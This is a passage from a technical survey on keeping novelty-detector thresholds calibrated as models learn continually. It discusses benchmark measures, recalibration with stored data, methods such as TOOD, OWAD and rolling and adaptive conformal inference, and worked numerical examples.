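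This definition suits a gate, which has to detect the next thing worth learning. It also tests whether the detector accepts a class once the model has learned it. But it can't be used to track the same novel images through the whole sequence, because they eventually become familiar.

ElAraby and colleagues use the second definition. Their novel images come from the same six collections after every task, so any fall in detection must come from the model or from the growing set of familiar images. This design is better for studying gradual decline. However, some of the collections, such as handwritten digits, are nothing like what a model of animals and vehicles would be taught next, and the detector never has to stop flagging something it used to flag correctly. An average over all six can also hide opposite changes in detection on images similar and dissimilar to the familiar ones.

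*Open-World Continual Learning* also defines a third, "closed-world" form of OOD detection, which treats the classes of one learned task as familiar and those of all other learned tasks as novel. This helps identify which task an input belongs to, but it doesn't test whether the detector can recognize classes the model hasn't learned.

In network intrusion detection, the familiar inputs are normal traffic, which changes over time, and attacks remain novel throughout. Researchers often divide a dataset by date and treat each period as a new task. Faber, Smendowski and Corizzo (2026) point out in *Towards Principled Continual Anomaly Detection* that two periods may contain nearly identical traffic, while a large change can happen within one period. A threshold carried over between two similar periods would look reliable simply because little had changed.

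To avoid this, they train a separate model on each candidate period and test it on all the others. They drop a period if no model can learn it, if too many models trained on other periods do almost as well on it as its own model, or if it behaves like a duplicate of another period. This yields five benchmarks from three large collections of network traffic. But they evaluate detectors with AUROC and a related ranking measure, so even these benchmarks don't directly show what happens to a threshold.

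### What the standard measures hide

AUROC doesn't depend on any one threshold, and most of these benchmarks compute FPR95 with a new threshold for each version of the model. After each update, the evaluator rescores the labelled test images and picks the threshold that passes 95% of the familiar ones, so the false-alarm rate is always 5%.

FPR95 doesn't measure the errors an operator sees with a carried-over threshold. In the earlier example of falling energy scores, it would include the 98% of novel images missed after refitting, but not the 99% false alarms before it.

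Detection error, another common measure, is even more generous. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) defines it as the lowest average of the two error rates over all possible thresholds, and Aljundi and colleagues also report the minimum possible error. This minimum measures how well a detector could do if its threshold were chosen by someone who already knew which test images were novel.

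Some benchmarks set the threshold using novel inputs instead. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors on agents trained by reinforcement learning, uses the threshold that catches 95% of the labelled anomalies and reports the false-alarm rate at that threshold. A threshold set this way can change with each set of outliers as well as with each model. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object to this because a deployed detector has to use one threshold for every kind of input it receives.

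The data used to set a threshold matter even when the model doesn't change. *Watchlist Challenge* (2024) evaluated the entries to a face-recognition competition twice, first with thresholds taken from the test data and then with thresholds fixed beforehand on validation data. Some entries gave nearly the same results both times, but others changed a great deal. Rankings based on test-set thresholds can therefore favour a system whose threshold is hard to set in advance.

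*SmoothOperator* (2026), a study of classifiers that must reject unknown classes, leaves out open-set accuracy because measuring it requires a threshold tuned on substitute outliers, often from another dataset. The result would depend partly on which outliers were chosen, as the ODIN figures above illustrate. But an operator also has to choose substitute outliers or rely on familiar data alone, so an evaluation that skips this step misses a real source of error.

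Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend setting one threshold from familiar data, or from validation outliers not used in the final test, and reporting both error rates for every novel dataset. They also propose a measure called AUTC, which averages the two error rates over all thresholds between 0 and 1. It favors detectors that leave a wide gap between familiar and novel scores, and it helps show how much a small shift in the scores would matter. But rescaling the scores changes AUTC, and it describes one version of a model at a time, so it doesn't measure the error of a threshold carried over from an earlier version either.

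For a model that keeps learning, the most informative addition would be to report both error rates at three thresholds after each update:

- the threshold carried over from the previous version
- a threshold refitted on calibration data, without using test labels
- the best threshold in hindsight, chosen from the test labels.

The difference between the first two shows what the operator gains by recalibrating, and the difference between the last two shows how much error comes from having to choose a threshold without seeing the test. The evaluator should report results separately for old and new classes, because an average can hide a high false-alarm rate on the oldest. The evaluator should also record when the model learns each outlier class, so that the class is counted as familiar from then on. Aljundi, Udayangani, ElAraby and their colleagues don't include error rates at a carried-over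 threshold among the measures they list for their benchmarks, and their tests contain far more novel inputs than most deployed systems would meet.

### Using known classes as stand-ins

An operator without a good outlier set can tune the threshold by treating some known classes as novel. *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) did this for a fixed model, treating half of the training classes as unknown. *Continual Improvement of Threshold-Based Novelty Detection* (Ejilemele and Mendez-Mendez, 2023) extended the idea to a model that learns new classes one at a time.

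They started from SHELS, a 2022 method that gives an image a similarity score for each known class. SHELS sets each class's threshold one standard deviation below the mean score of its training images, and it flags an image as novel if it falls below the threshold for every class. Ejilemele and Mendez-Mendez replaced the fixed "one" with a multiplier η chosen as follows:

1. Leave out one known class, train a model on the rest, and find the η that best separates the two. Repeat for every known class and average the results.
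2. Use this η to look for new classes. When the detector finds one, request labelled training images of it.
3. Before the model learns the new class, find the η that would have worked best for detecting it.
4. Average that value with the current η, let the model learn the class, and recompute the mean and standard deviation for every older class.

Step 3 avoids the ageing problem because each new class serves as an outlier only while it's still novel. But the estimate lags behind, because step 4 averages the old η with the latest optimum and so moves η only halfway to that optimum each time.

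They tested the method on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, the model started with five random classes and the other five were added one by one. They repeated the experiment ten times. The table shows the MNIST runs in which they chose η to maximise the geometric mean of the accuracies on familiar and novel images. The "look-ahead" method finds the best η using images of the next class, which a detector in real use would not have yet.

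| Known classes | η, estimated | η, look-ahead | Novel images caught, SHELS (%) | Caught, estimated η (%) | Caught, look-ahead η (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.55 | 96.8 | 90.8 | 93.6 |
| 6 | 1.56 | 1.17 | 56.6 | 67.8 | 85.5 |
| 7 | 1.36 | 0.59 | 28.1 | 39.4 | 66.2 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 25.6 | 43.6 | 64.2 |
| 9 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 21.5 | 62.7 | 67.0 |

The first estimate was almost exactly right. The best η then dropped quickly, so the detector needed to become stricter about what it accepted as familiar. The estimate took several classes to catch up. With seven known classes, Ejilemele and Mendez-Mendez's method had an overall accuracy of 57.7%, against 61.8% for the look-ahead method, which fairly supports their conclusion that the two closely match. But a gate depends on catching the novel images, and their method caught 27 percentage points fewer of them. The results also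 varied widely between runs, and the improvement over SHELS in novel images caught was statistically significant only with nine known classes.

Something other than η probably accounts for part of the improvement. With seven known classes, the estimated η of 1.36 was looser than SHELS's fixed value of 1, so the new method should have caught fewer novel images on the same scores. Instead it caught more, and it was also slightly more accurate on familiar images. One possible explanation is that the new method computes each class's mean and standard deviation differently, using only correctly classified images and updating them after each new class.

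On CIFAR-10, the classifier became the limiting factor because it had forgotten too much for any threshold to help much. With nine known classes, SHELS detected no novel images and classified 12% of familiar ones correctly, about the same as random guessing. The new method detected 60% of novel images but classified only 5% of familiar ones correctly.

The initial stage requires one extra training run for each known class. After that, the method trains only one model, but it must keep all the old training data to recompute the scores. It sets thresholds from the scores of training images rather than a separate calibration set. It also learns only from new classes that the detector detects, so a class the detector misses never helps to correct the threshold.

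### Refreshed and synthetic outliers

Newer work tries to replace the fixed outlier set with either fresh examples from the stream or artificial ones. *CONCLAD* (Rios, Ndiour and colleagues, 2024) uses fresh examples. At each new task, the system selects a very small number of ambiguous inputs for a person to label, then uses the labels to update the model. These examples are current, but they are deliberately difficult, so the share that the detector gets wrong isn't an estimate of its overall miss rate.

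Synthetic outliers are easier to obtain than real ones, and an operator can make new ones after every update. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) creates them from information about the familiar data and uses them to choose how many logits a detector should use. This gave a similar choice and comparable performance to using several real outlier datasets. But using 20% of the logits also worked well, so this wasn't a demanding test of the synthetic outliers. Choosing a setting is also easier than choosing a threshold, because the outliers only have to produce the correct ranking of the options, not realistic scores.

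*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) trains text detectors on generated outliers. On one task involving chat responses, detection accuracy was 94.8%, compared with 95.2% for a detector trained on real outliers. This is a strong baseline because that detector had trained on the same kind of novel text it was tested on. In some tests with maths or programming problems as the novel text, FPR95 was zero. Neither of these two studies followed a model through successive updates, so they don't show whether regenerated outliers would keep a threshold accurate.

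Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, also use a generative model to find plausible outliers that the current detector most confidently accepts as familiar. Repeating this search after each update would keep the test from getting easier as the model learns. The search would find the detector's worst mistakes but not how often they occur in practice, so a threshold tuned on these outliers would usually produce too many false alarms. The operator would also have to check that the generated images don't show something the model has since learned.

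## When and how should the detector be refitted?

The simplest repair after a model update is to recalibrate as described earlier, by scoring the calibration set again and resetting the threshold. This takes one forward pass per example and no training. It restores the conformal guarantee if the calibration examples resemble the familiar inputs the model now receives.

### What to store

The operator has to store the raw inputs, because old scores can't be used to set a threshold for the new model. Stored features can be used only if the part of the network that produces them is frozen. Space is rarely a problem, since 1,000 CIFAR images take about 3 MB, but privacy rules may forbid keeping old data.

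The calibration set also has to grow as the model learns new classes. Before training on bicycles, the operator should set aside a random sample of the labelled bicycle images and keep it out of all later training. The calibration set should also match the mix of familiar classes the camera sees. If nine familiar inputs in ten are cars, calibrating on equal numbers of cars, pedestrians and bicycles will usually produce a different false-alarm rate in use from the one intended.

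Even with the right mix, a single threshold can flag some classes far more often than others. Suppose half the familiar inputs come from old classes with an average energy score of 10 and half from new classes with an average of 16, where higher means more familiar and both standard deviations are 3. A threshold of about 6.2 gives 5% false alarms overall, but it flags 10% of old-class inputs and almost no new-class inputs. The operator can avoid this by comparing each input only with calibration examples that the model assigns to the same class. Each class then needs at least 19 calibration examples for a 5% false-alarm rate, and collecting 99 for each of 100 classes would take 9,900.

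Fuhrman, Gungor and Rosing (2026), in *ACORN-IDS*, refit an intrusion detector after every update. Their system learns features from unlabelled network traffic and keeps a small store of traffic known to be clean. After each period it does the following:

1. Update the feature extractor.
2. Combine the period's clean traffic with up to 10,000 stored examples from earlier periods.
3. Refit a principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the features of clean traffic vary most. An input's score is the squared error left when these directions alone reconstruct its features.
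4. Reset the threshold to the mean plus two standard deviations of the scores on a held-back 20% of the clean data.

The last step should give about 2.3% false alarms if the scores follow a normal distribution. Squared errors usually have a longer upper tail, and the rate would be 5% if they followed an exponential distribution. Using a conformal quantile of the same held-back scores would avoid assuming a normal distribution. Fuhrman and colleagues report a threshold-free measure and F1, which combines precision and recall, but they don't report the false-alarm rate, so their results don't show how close it came to 2.3%.

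Reservoir sampling fills the store, giving every example seen so far the same chance of being kept. A more selective method did better on future attacks but led to more forgetting of earlier periods. Random selection also suits calibration because it preserves the spread of the scores. ElAraby and colleagues found that choosing images by herding, which picks a set whose average is close to the class average, changed AUROC by only 0.02 points. But AUROC doesn't measure the main risk, that a set of typical images will contain too few of the unusual ones that determine the threshold.

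### Why replayed examples make a biased calibration set

Images in the replay buffer look too familiar to calibrate on, because the model has trained on them. The error can be large. Suppose buffer images have an average energy score of 12 and new images 10, both with a standard deviation of 2. The threshold that flags 5% of the buffer is about 8.7, and it flags 26% of the new images. Even half that gap would raise the false-alarm rate to about 13%.

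The remedy is to divide the store into a part for replay and a part that the model never trains on. According to Gupta and colleagues, BiC, one of the learning methods compared earlier, similarly holds out some stored examples to fit the small correction it applies to the outputs. With a buffer of 2,000 images, reserving 500 for calibration would give a false-alarm rate within about one percentage point of 5% in most cases. However, the model would have fewer examples to replay, so it may forget more.

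Calibrating on the newest task alone is no better, since it favours the newest classes. Gupta and colleagues do this for detectors with adjustable settings, such as one that caps unusually large feature values, and overwrite the old settings after every task. This is reasonable for a benchmark with many detectors, but not for a deployed gate.

### Recentring the scores task by task

Resetting a threshold can't help when familiar and novel scores overlap, as in the earlier example of falling energy scores. ElAraby and colleagues developed Task-Aware OOD Score Calibration (TOOD), a method that needs no retraining, to correct the confidence gap before anyone sets a threshold.

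The ordinary energy score combines the logits of every class. TOOD computes a separate energy for each task t, using only the logits f of the classes introduced in that task:

Eₜ(x) = log Σ exp f_c(x), summed over the classes c in task t.

As in the examples above, a higher value means more familiar. After each update, TOOD passes the stored examples of each task through the model and records the mean μₜ of their own task's energy. It then shifts every task's energy so that this mean matches that of a reference task, normally the newest:

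Eₜ′(x) = Eₜ(x) + μ_ref − μₜ.

A second version uses the median mₜ and the median absolute deviation sₜ, a measure of spread that a few extreme scores hardly affect:

Eₜ′(x) = (Eₜ(x) − mₜ) × s_ref / sₜ + m_ref.

The final score is the largest of the recentred energies. TOOD needs a record of which task introduced each class, but it doesn't need the task label of a new input.

TOOD can change how inputs rank because it shifts each task's energies by a different amount before taking the maximum. Adding the same number to every input's score would leave the ranking unchanged. In this made-up example, the mean energy is 6 for task 1 and 18 for task 2, so TOOD adds 12 to every task 1 energy.

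| Image | Task 1 energy | Task 2 energy | Ordinary energy | Recentred energies | TOOD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, from task 1 | 6 | 1 | 6.0 | 18 and 1 | 18 |
| Familiar, from task 2 | 2 | 18 | 18.0 | 14 and 18 | 18 |
| Novel | 2 | 7 | 7.0 | 14 and 7 | 14 |

The ordinary energy ranks the novel image as more familiar than the task 1 image, and TOOD corrects the order. But TOOD also doubles the novel image's score, so the gap between it and the task 2 image shrinks from 11 to 4. If the novel image's task 1 energy had been 7 instead of 2, its TOOD score would have been 19, higher than both familiar images' scores. The method therefore relies on novel images having low energies for every task.

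ElAraby and colleagues also add half the difference between the two largest recentred energies. This bonus tends to favour familiar images because they usually have one dominant task. Their main results include the bonus. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results, as percentages, for the version that uses means, with softmax confidence for comparison.

| Learning method | AUROC: energy | AUROC: TOOD | AUROC: softmax confidence | Missed at 5% false alarms: energy | Missed at 5% false alarms: TOOD |
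|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 65.9 | 66.5 | 63.0 | 77.6 | 75.4 |
| BiC | 67.2 | 71.6 | 68.3 | 69.1 | 66.9 |
| DER | 61.2 | 69.3 | 69.0 | 74.1 | 68.3 |
| WA | 78.1 | 78.3 | 74.2 | 59.5 | 59.3 |
| LwF | 72.2 | 73.2 | 66.3 | 70.4 | 68.6 |

The gain is largest with DER, but softmax confidence does almost as well there without recentring. In every row, TOOD still misses more than half of the novel images at a 5% false-alarm rate.

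The small gain with iCaRL is puzzling, because TOOD recovered most of the 35 points of AUROC that first-task images had lost in the run described earlier. First-task images at the final stage count for 1/25 of the average in the table, so recovering even half of those points would alone raise the average by 0.7, yet it rose by only 0.6. Recentring probably made detection slightly worse for some newer tasks, as in the example above. In a separate test, the bonus added 0.9 points with iCaRL and 2.4 with DER, so recentring alone may do nothing for iCaRL. With BiC, the bonus lowered AUROC by 1.1 points.

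In single runs on a stream of 100 ImageNet tasks, TOOD raised BiC's AUROC from 59.2% to 65.2% but lowered WA's from 70.1% to 65.7%. WA already balances the outputs of old and new classes, so TOOD had little to correct, and choosing from 100 energies gives a novel image more chances to get a high one.

TOOD doesn't repair crowded features either. When ElAraby and colleagues applied the same recentring to distances, AUROC fell by 0.76 points. Changing the model can help more. Ten epochs of fine-tuning with an existing method that adjusts the energies raised iCaRL's AUROC on CIFAR-10 to 73.5%, but slightly lowered it on CIFAR-100.

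An operator using TOOD still has to set a threshold after each update, preferably with examples that weren't used to compute the means. The choice of reference task has almost no effect on AUROC, but it sets the scale of the scores. If the reference is always the newest task, the scale changes with every update, and so does the correct threshold. Matching every task to a fixed number would remove that source of drift.

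### Keeping feature statistics up to date

Detectors based on distance need new class means and covariances as well as a new threshold. If the features are frozen, the operator can add a class without revisiting old data. The new class gets its own mean, and the shared covariance becomes a weighted average:

Σ_new = (N_old Σ_old + S) / (N_old + N_added),

where the N's count examples and S adds up (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ over the new examples, with h an example's features and μ the mean of its class. This gives exactly the same result as recomputing everything. When the features move, it combines measurements from different versions of the network.

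One solution is to pass stored examples through the new network and recompute the old means, which Gupta and colleagues describe as common practice among methods that classify by nearest mean. These means are imprecise when few examples are stored. With normally distributed features, a known covariance and 20 examples per class, a new image's squared Mahalanobis distance is on average 5% larger than it would be from the true mean. This increase matters more when there are many features, because the distances then vary less relative to their average. A threshold calculated for 5% false alarms would give about 9% with 64 features and 20% with 512. Rescoring a separate calibration set corrects this. The examples used to compute the means are unsuitable for calibration because they lie closer to those means than new images do.

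Without stored examples, the operator can estimate how far the old class means have moved by passing the current task's images through the network before and after training. The operator then shifts each old mean by a weighted average of those images' movements, giving the most weight to images that started near it. For example, if a stored mean is 4.0 on some feature and two nearby images with equal weight increased by 0.7 and 0.9, the corrected mean is 4.8. This works only if some new images lie close to the old class and move the way it does. The method doesn't update the covariance, and errors can build up over many updates. A later section covers a related realignment for the internal activations of language models.

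Freezing the feature extractor avoids the problem. *incDFM* (Rios, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) fits a separate PCA to each class's features from a frozen, pretrained image network and never changes that PCA afterwards. An image's score is its smallest reconstruction error over all known classes. At each stage, the system receives an unlabelled batch containing familiar images and one new class. It first selects only the images with the highest scores and fits a provisional PCA to them. It then looks for more images that the old PCAs reconstruct badly and the new one reconstructs well, and repeats the process for several rounds.

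The system needed examples of familiar classes to decide when to stop. Rios, Ahuja and colleagues explain in the *Supplementary Materials* to the same paper that it set aside a small share of the novel images it detected, without using them for fitting. At later stages, when those classes were familiar, it used these images as the validation set. It counted the images in the new batch that scored above, say, the 95th percentile of the validation scores, and stopped when none remained or it reached a maximum number of rounds.

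This gives the detector held-out familiar data without any human labels, but the detector selected those examples. They are probably the clearest members of each class, and some may belong to other classes. Setting the threshold at the 95th percentile of their scores may therefore not give a 5% false-alarm rate.

On CIFAR-10, incDFM averaged an AUROC of 98.2%, against 74.0% for a version that selected all the novel images at once. Giving the simpler version the correct novel images to learn from raised its AUROC to 83.0%, so its selection mistakes accounted for about a third of the gap. The simpler version also worked best with a threshold at the 55th percentile of the validation scores, which flags nearly half of familiar images. But incDFM had advantages that a gate judging one input at a time lacks. It could examine a whole batch before deciding, and in the main experiments half of each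 batch was novel.

### After every update, on a schedule or on evidence

When a model learns in large batches, it makes sense to recalibrate after every update because doing so adds little compute. In ElAraby and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, learning one task took 170 passes through 10,000 images, so the model trained on an image 1.7 million times. Rescoring 1,000 calibration images would add less than 0.1% to that. If a model updates after every input, rescoring 1,000 examples each time would take too much compute, so its operator has to recalibrate at intervals. The next section covers thresholds that move after every input.

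Refits for changes in the world are harder to schedule because the operator isn't told when those changes happen. Rescoring old calibration examples doesn't help if familiar inputs no longer look like them. The operator needs recent examples that someone has confirmed as familiar, and labelling takes time. The operator could label a small sample every month, or wait until there is evidence that the incoming inputs have changed.

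A conformal test martingale provides such evidence by betting against exchangeability. It ranks each new score among all the scores so far, breaking ties at random, and converts the rank to a p-value. If the inputs are exchangeable and the scoring rule is fixed, the p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The test starts with wealth M₀ = 1 and updates it after each input:

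Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ × f(pₜ),

where the betting function f is never negative and averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. No betting function can make money on average while exchangeability holds, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. An operator can therefore check it after every input without raising the risk of a false alarm.

For example, let f be 3 when p is at most 0.1 and 7/9 otherwise. If 25% of inputs start to fall in the most unfamiliar tenth, the wealth grows by about 9% per input and, starting from 1, passes 100 after roughly 53 inputs. Before the change, however, it shrinks by about 11% per input. After 200 ordinary inputs, it would take about 270 inputs after the change to get back to 1.

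Resetting the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1 solves this but weakens the guarantee. With an alarm threshold of 10,000, the test guarantees only that the average wait for a false alarm is at least 10,000 inputs. It detects the same change after about 107 inputs.

The test has to add each new input to the reference set as it runs, because chance differences between a fixed set and the stream can build up into a false alarm. After each model update, the test also has to restart, with any reference inputs the model has trained on removed and the rest rescored.

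An alarm doesn't identify its cause, because a sudden run of bicycles produces low p-values just as a change in the appearance of cars does. To test only familiar inputs, the operator has to feed the martingale a random sample of inputs that people have confirmed as familiar.

### OWAD: checking, labelling and adapting

Han, Wang and colleagues, in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (2023), built a system called OWAD that checks for change at chosen times and uses the result to decide what people should label. It works with security detectors that learn only from normal activity. The system has four steps:

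1. Convert each score into the share of known normal examples that look less normal. This is almost the same as a conformal p-value, but OWAD fits a smoother curve to it.
2. Compare histograms of the converted scores for old and recent inputs. A permutation test shuffles the old and recent labels many times to see how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the real one.
3. If the difference is significant, find a small set of recent inputs that, together with the old inputs still worth keeping, reproduces the recent histogram. People label these inputs and remove any real attacks.
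4. Train on the confirmed inputs while penalising changes to the weights that matter for the old inputs still worth keeping.

The conversion in step 1 helps because the raw scores of one detector were nearly all between 0.9 and 1, so a histogram showed little. On real changes in network traffic and system logs, the test gave p-values of 0.13 and 0.06 with raw scores, and 0.00 for both after conversion. It also correctly found no shift when nothing had changed, but Han and colleagues tested that case by comparing a dataset with a subset of itself, which is easier than comparing two separate samples. They also treat a p-value near 1 as the ideal result when nothing has changed, although a valid test should then give values spread evenly from 0 to 1.

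In a test on supercomputer logs, OWAD adapted DeepLog, which flags a log entry when it isn't among the most likely next entries. OWAD adapted the model once, in the first period after training, using labels for at most 30% of the recent data. Compared with the original model, false alarms in that period fell from 2,404 to 1,491 and misses from 135 to 120. Two periods later, the adapted model had 2,519 false alarms instead of 6,585, and 35 misses instead of 39. Retraining on old and new data with the same labelling budget still left 6,213 false alarms.

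Han and colleagues also tried OWAD for 18 weeks on security logs from a Chinese power grid. The table gives the number of false alarms on three devices, with p-values from the shift test in brackets.

| Device | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, original model | Week 18, adapted in week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 (0.999) | 79 (0.257) | not adapted |
| B | 45 | 1,027 (0.000) | 1,678 (0.000) | 154 |
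| C | 68 | 3,071 (0.000) | 3,103 (0.000) | 98 |

The selected logs helped explain the changes. Device B had a very different number of users and more file transfers, and a system update had changed the order in which device C started its services. Labelling about 200 selected logs took an operator half an hour. Nobody knew which real attacks the logs contained, so the trial can't show whether adaptation made the detector miss more attacks.

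Device A shows a weakness of comparing whole distributions. Its false alarms rose from 14 to 79, but the test detected no shift. False alarms come from the far end of the distribution, which may contribute very little to a histogram of all the scores. If the weekly volume of logs was similar, the rise is much too large to be chance, and counting false alarms would have revealed it. Repeated tests also need a stricter cut-off. An operator who ran this test every week at the usual 0.05 level would have a 93% chance of wrongly detecting a shift at least once in a year, if the weekly results were independent.

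Han and colleagues recommend checking after events such as system updates, as well as at fixed intervals. They also found that adapting early gave better results later. On the supercomputer logs, a model adapted in the first period had an F-score of about 0.65 in the third, while one adapted in the second period scored below 0.45. This result comes from one dataset, but it is a reason not to wait for overwhelming evidence before adapting.

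### Was it the model or the world?

OWAD compares old and recent inputs using the same model, so it detects changes in the inputs. To check whether a model update has also shifted the scores, the operator must score the same inputs with the old and new models. Doing both checks requires an archive of familiar inputs from the last calibration, a recent random sample that people have confirmed as familiar, and a copy of the old model.

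1. Score the archive with the old and new models. Any difference comes from the model, because the inputs are identical.
2. Score the archive and the recent sample with one model. Any difference beyond sampling error comes from the inputs.

Suppose the archive has 1,000 inputs, the recent sample has 400, and the threshold carried over from the old model gives these false-alarm rates:

| Model | Archive | Recent sample |
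|---|---|---|
| Old | 5% (50 of 1,000) | 9% (36 of 400) |
| New | 14% (140 of 1,000) | 22% (88 of 400) |

The update raised the false-alarm rate on the same inputs from 5% to 14%. The change in the world seems to have added 4 points with the old model and 8 with the new one. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spreads, the two models are about equally sensitive to this change, since recent inputs score about 0.3 standard deviations higher than archived ones with both. In that case, false alarms increased more with the new model only because more of its scores lie near the old threshold.

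Resetting the threshold on the archive would bring the new model's false-alarm rate on archived inputs back to 5%, but the rate on recent inputs would still be about 9%. The operator would need to calibrate on recent inputs to bring that rate down to about 5%. With 400 of them, the true rate would usually be within about one percentage point of 5%. If the recent sample had matched the archive, rescoring the old calibration set would have been enough.

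The comparison works only if the new model hasn't trained on the archive, since training would make those inputs look more familiar and hide part of the model's effect. The comparison should also include only classes that both models have learned. If bicycles are in the recent sample but not in the archive, the old model will correctly flag them as novel, and the operator may mistake that for a change in the appearance of cars. The recent sample also has to include both inputs the detector flagged and inputs it passed. A sample of only passed inputs would have a false-alarm rate of zero under the current model and threshold, however badly calibrated the detector had become.

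## Can the threshold be kept right while learning continues?

When a model learns from one input at a time, its scores move between scheduled refits, so its operator needs a correction that takes little enough computation to apply after every input or every label. Most such corrections rely on scoring each input before the model learns from it.

Suppose a photograph of a car scores 4.1 for unfamiliarity when it arrives and 3.2 after the model has trained on it. Like the score of a replayed image, the 3.2 is no use for calibration, but the 4.1 shows how the model scores a car photograph it hasn't trained on. Each familiar input can therefore supply one calibration score on arrival and then serve as training data, so the operator doesn't have to reserve a separate set. Because new scores keep arriving, the threshold also doesn't depend on one lucky or unlucky calibration set. Balinsky and Balinsky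 (2025), in *When Can We Reuse a Calibration Set for Multiple Conformal Predictions?*, warn that using one set for many decisions can weaken the conformal guarantee.

The difficulty is that these scores come from different versions of the model, whose scales may differ.

### Comparing inputs under past versions of the model

Rolling conformal prediction solves this by never comparing scores from two versions. Cheng, Liang and Barber (2026), in *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training*, compare the new input with each past input under the version of the model that existed just before it learned from that past input. With n past inputs Z₁, …, Zₙ, and with sᵢ as the unfamiliarity score from the version that had seen only the inputs before Zᵢ, the p-value is

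p = (1 + number of i for which sᵢ(Zᵢ) ≥ sᵢ(new input)) / (n + 1).

Here is a made-up example with three past inputs and a model whose scores shrink as it learns:

| Past input | Its score on arrival | New input's score under the same version | Past input at least as unfamiliar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 12 | yes |
| 2 | 9 | 11 | no |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | no |

The p-value is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. Comparing the stored scores 18, 9 and 5 with the newest version's score of 7 would take less computation, but it would give 0.75 because two of the stored scores come from versions with a larger scale.

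Cheng and colleagues designed the method for prediction sets, which are sets of possible answers meant to contain the true one. They prove that a set built at level α contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − 2α. The guarantee requires exchangeable data, but it holds for any training procedure, even if the model changes completely from one step to the next.

The proof doesn't depend on what the score measures, so the theorem also applies to a gate. If the gate flags an input when p is at most α, it flags a new familiar input with probability at most 2α. Setting α to 2.5% therefore guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. Cheng and colleagues did not test this application. The guarantee requires past inputs that people have confirmed as familiar, chosen without regard to whether the gate flagged them.

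#### Why the bound is 2α

This example uses n = 99 and α = 0.05, and assumes that the familiar inputs are independent draws from one source, with no tied scores. Each past input has some chance of looking less unfamiliar than a fresh familiar input would under the version that scored it. Because both inputs are new to that version, this chance is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however the model learned. The chances for different past inputs are also independent.

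On average, a new familiar input has a 1% chance of exceeding the past input that is hardest to exceed, a 2% chance for the next hardest, and so on up to 9% for the ninth. It therefore exceeds 0.45 of these nine on average. The gate flags the new input only if it exceeds at least 95 of the 99 past inputs. A flagged input can fail to exceed at most four, so it must exceed at least five of the nine. A count that averages 0.45 reaches five at most 9% of the time, since 0.45/5 = 0.09. The general bound is 2α − 1/(n + 1), and Cheng and colleagues extend it to exchangeable data with a longer argument.

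With one fixed model, the flagging rate would be 5%, because an input that exceeds a hard reference also exceeds every easier one. That is no longer guaranteed when the model changes. Suppose odd-numbered versions rank inputs one way and even-numbered versions reverse the order of the top 9.8%. Averaged over the versions, every input in that group exceeds about 95.1% of the past inputs, so the gate flags all 9.8%. Other arrangements can push the rate below α, even to zero, making the gate much less sensitive than intended.

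If the versions settle and rank most pairs of inputs in the same order, the rate approaches α. The proven bound is then α + 2√ν, where ν is the share of pairs that change order. For α = 0.05, this improves on 2α only if fewer than about one pair in 1,600 changes order, so it helps little while the model is still learning quickly. The guarantee is also an average over possible streams. For a single stream, the general bound adds a margin that, at 90% confidence, falls below five percentage points only after about 740,000 past inputs.

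#### Experiments and costs

In practice the rate was much closer to α. Cheng and colleagues fitted a linear regression with 200 features to 40,000 examples, one at a time, and the average coverage over 100 streams almost exactly matched the target. A five-class logistic regression gave similar results. In shorter regression streams, the prediction intervals had about the same coverage as those from a method that reserved some data for calibration, but were narrower. They also trained a small neural network on 60,000 handwritten digits, showing it each image once, and found reasonable coverage on 1,000 test images.

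These are favourable conditions. The data came from one unchanging source, none of the models had to learn a new class partway through, and the classifiers' training steps shrank over time, which makes the later versions resemble one another. The digit experiment was also run only once.

A gate can keep flagging a class as novel after the model has learned it. Suppose there are 900 past inputs from before the model learned bicycles. The gate compares a new bicycle with each of them using a model version that had never seen a bicycle, so the bicycle looks more unfamiliar than nearly all of them. If a bicycle looks like an average familiar input to the later versions, the gate will keep flagging bicycles until it has about 100 past inputs from those versions. With 9,000 old inputs, it would need about 1,000 from the later versions. The operator can avoid this delay by dropping the old comparisons,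 but then the gate can't flag anything at α = 0.05 until it has 19 new comparisons.

To account for gradual change, the theorem adds twice the average distance between the past distributions and the current one to its bound. If bicycles now make up 5% of familiar inputs and all the past inputs predate them, the bound rises from 10% to 20%.

The main drawback is that the operator has to store the old versions and run them. If each past input has its own version, 1,000 past inputs require 1,000 versions and 1,000 forward passes for each new input. Fewer are enough if the model learns in batches, because all the past inputs that arrive between two updates can share a version. With monthly updates and 50 confirmed inputs a month, 20 versions cover 1,000 past inputs. For an image network with 11 million weights, 20 versions take up about 0.9 GB. For a language model with 14 billion weights, they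 take up about 560 GB, unless most of the weights are frozen and the operator stores only the ones that change.

### Moving the threshold after each decision

Adaptive conformal inference needs no old versions. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep the target error rate α fixed but let the working level αₜ move after every decision:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

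For a gate, errₜ is 1 if the gate flagged a familiar input and 0 if it passed one. Novel inputs cause no update. The gate flags an input when its p-value is at most αₜ. The step size γ sets how far each decision moves the level, and Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their experiments. Here are five familiar inputs with a target of 5%:

| Step | Working level | p-value | Gate's decision | Next level |
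|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05000 | 0.030 | flag | 0.04525 |
| 2 | 0.04525 | 0.400 | pass | 0.04550 |
| 3 | 0.04550 | 0.020 | flag | 0.04075 |
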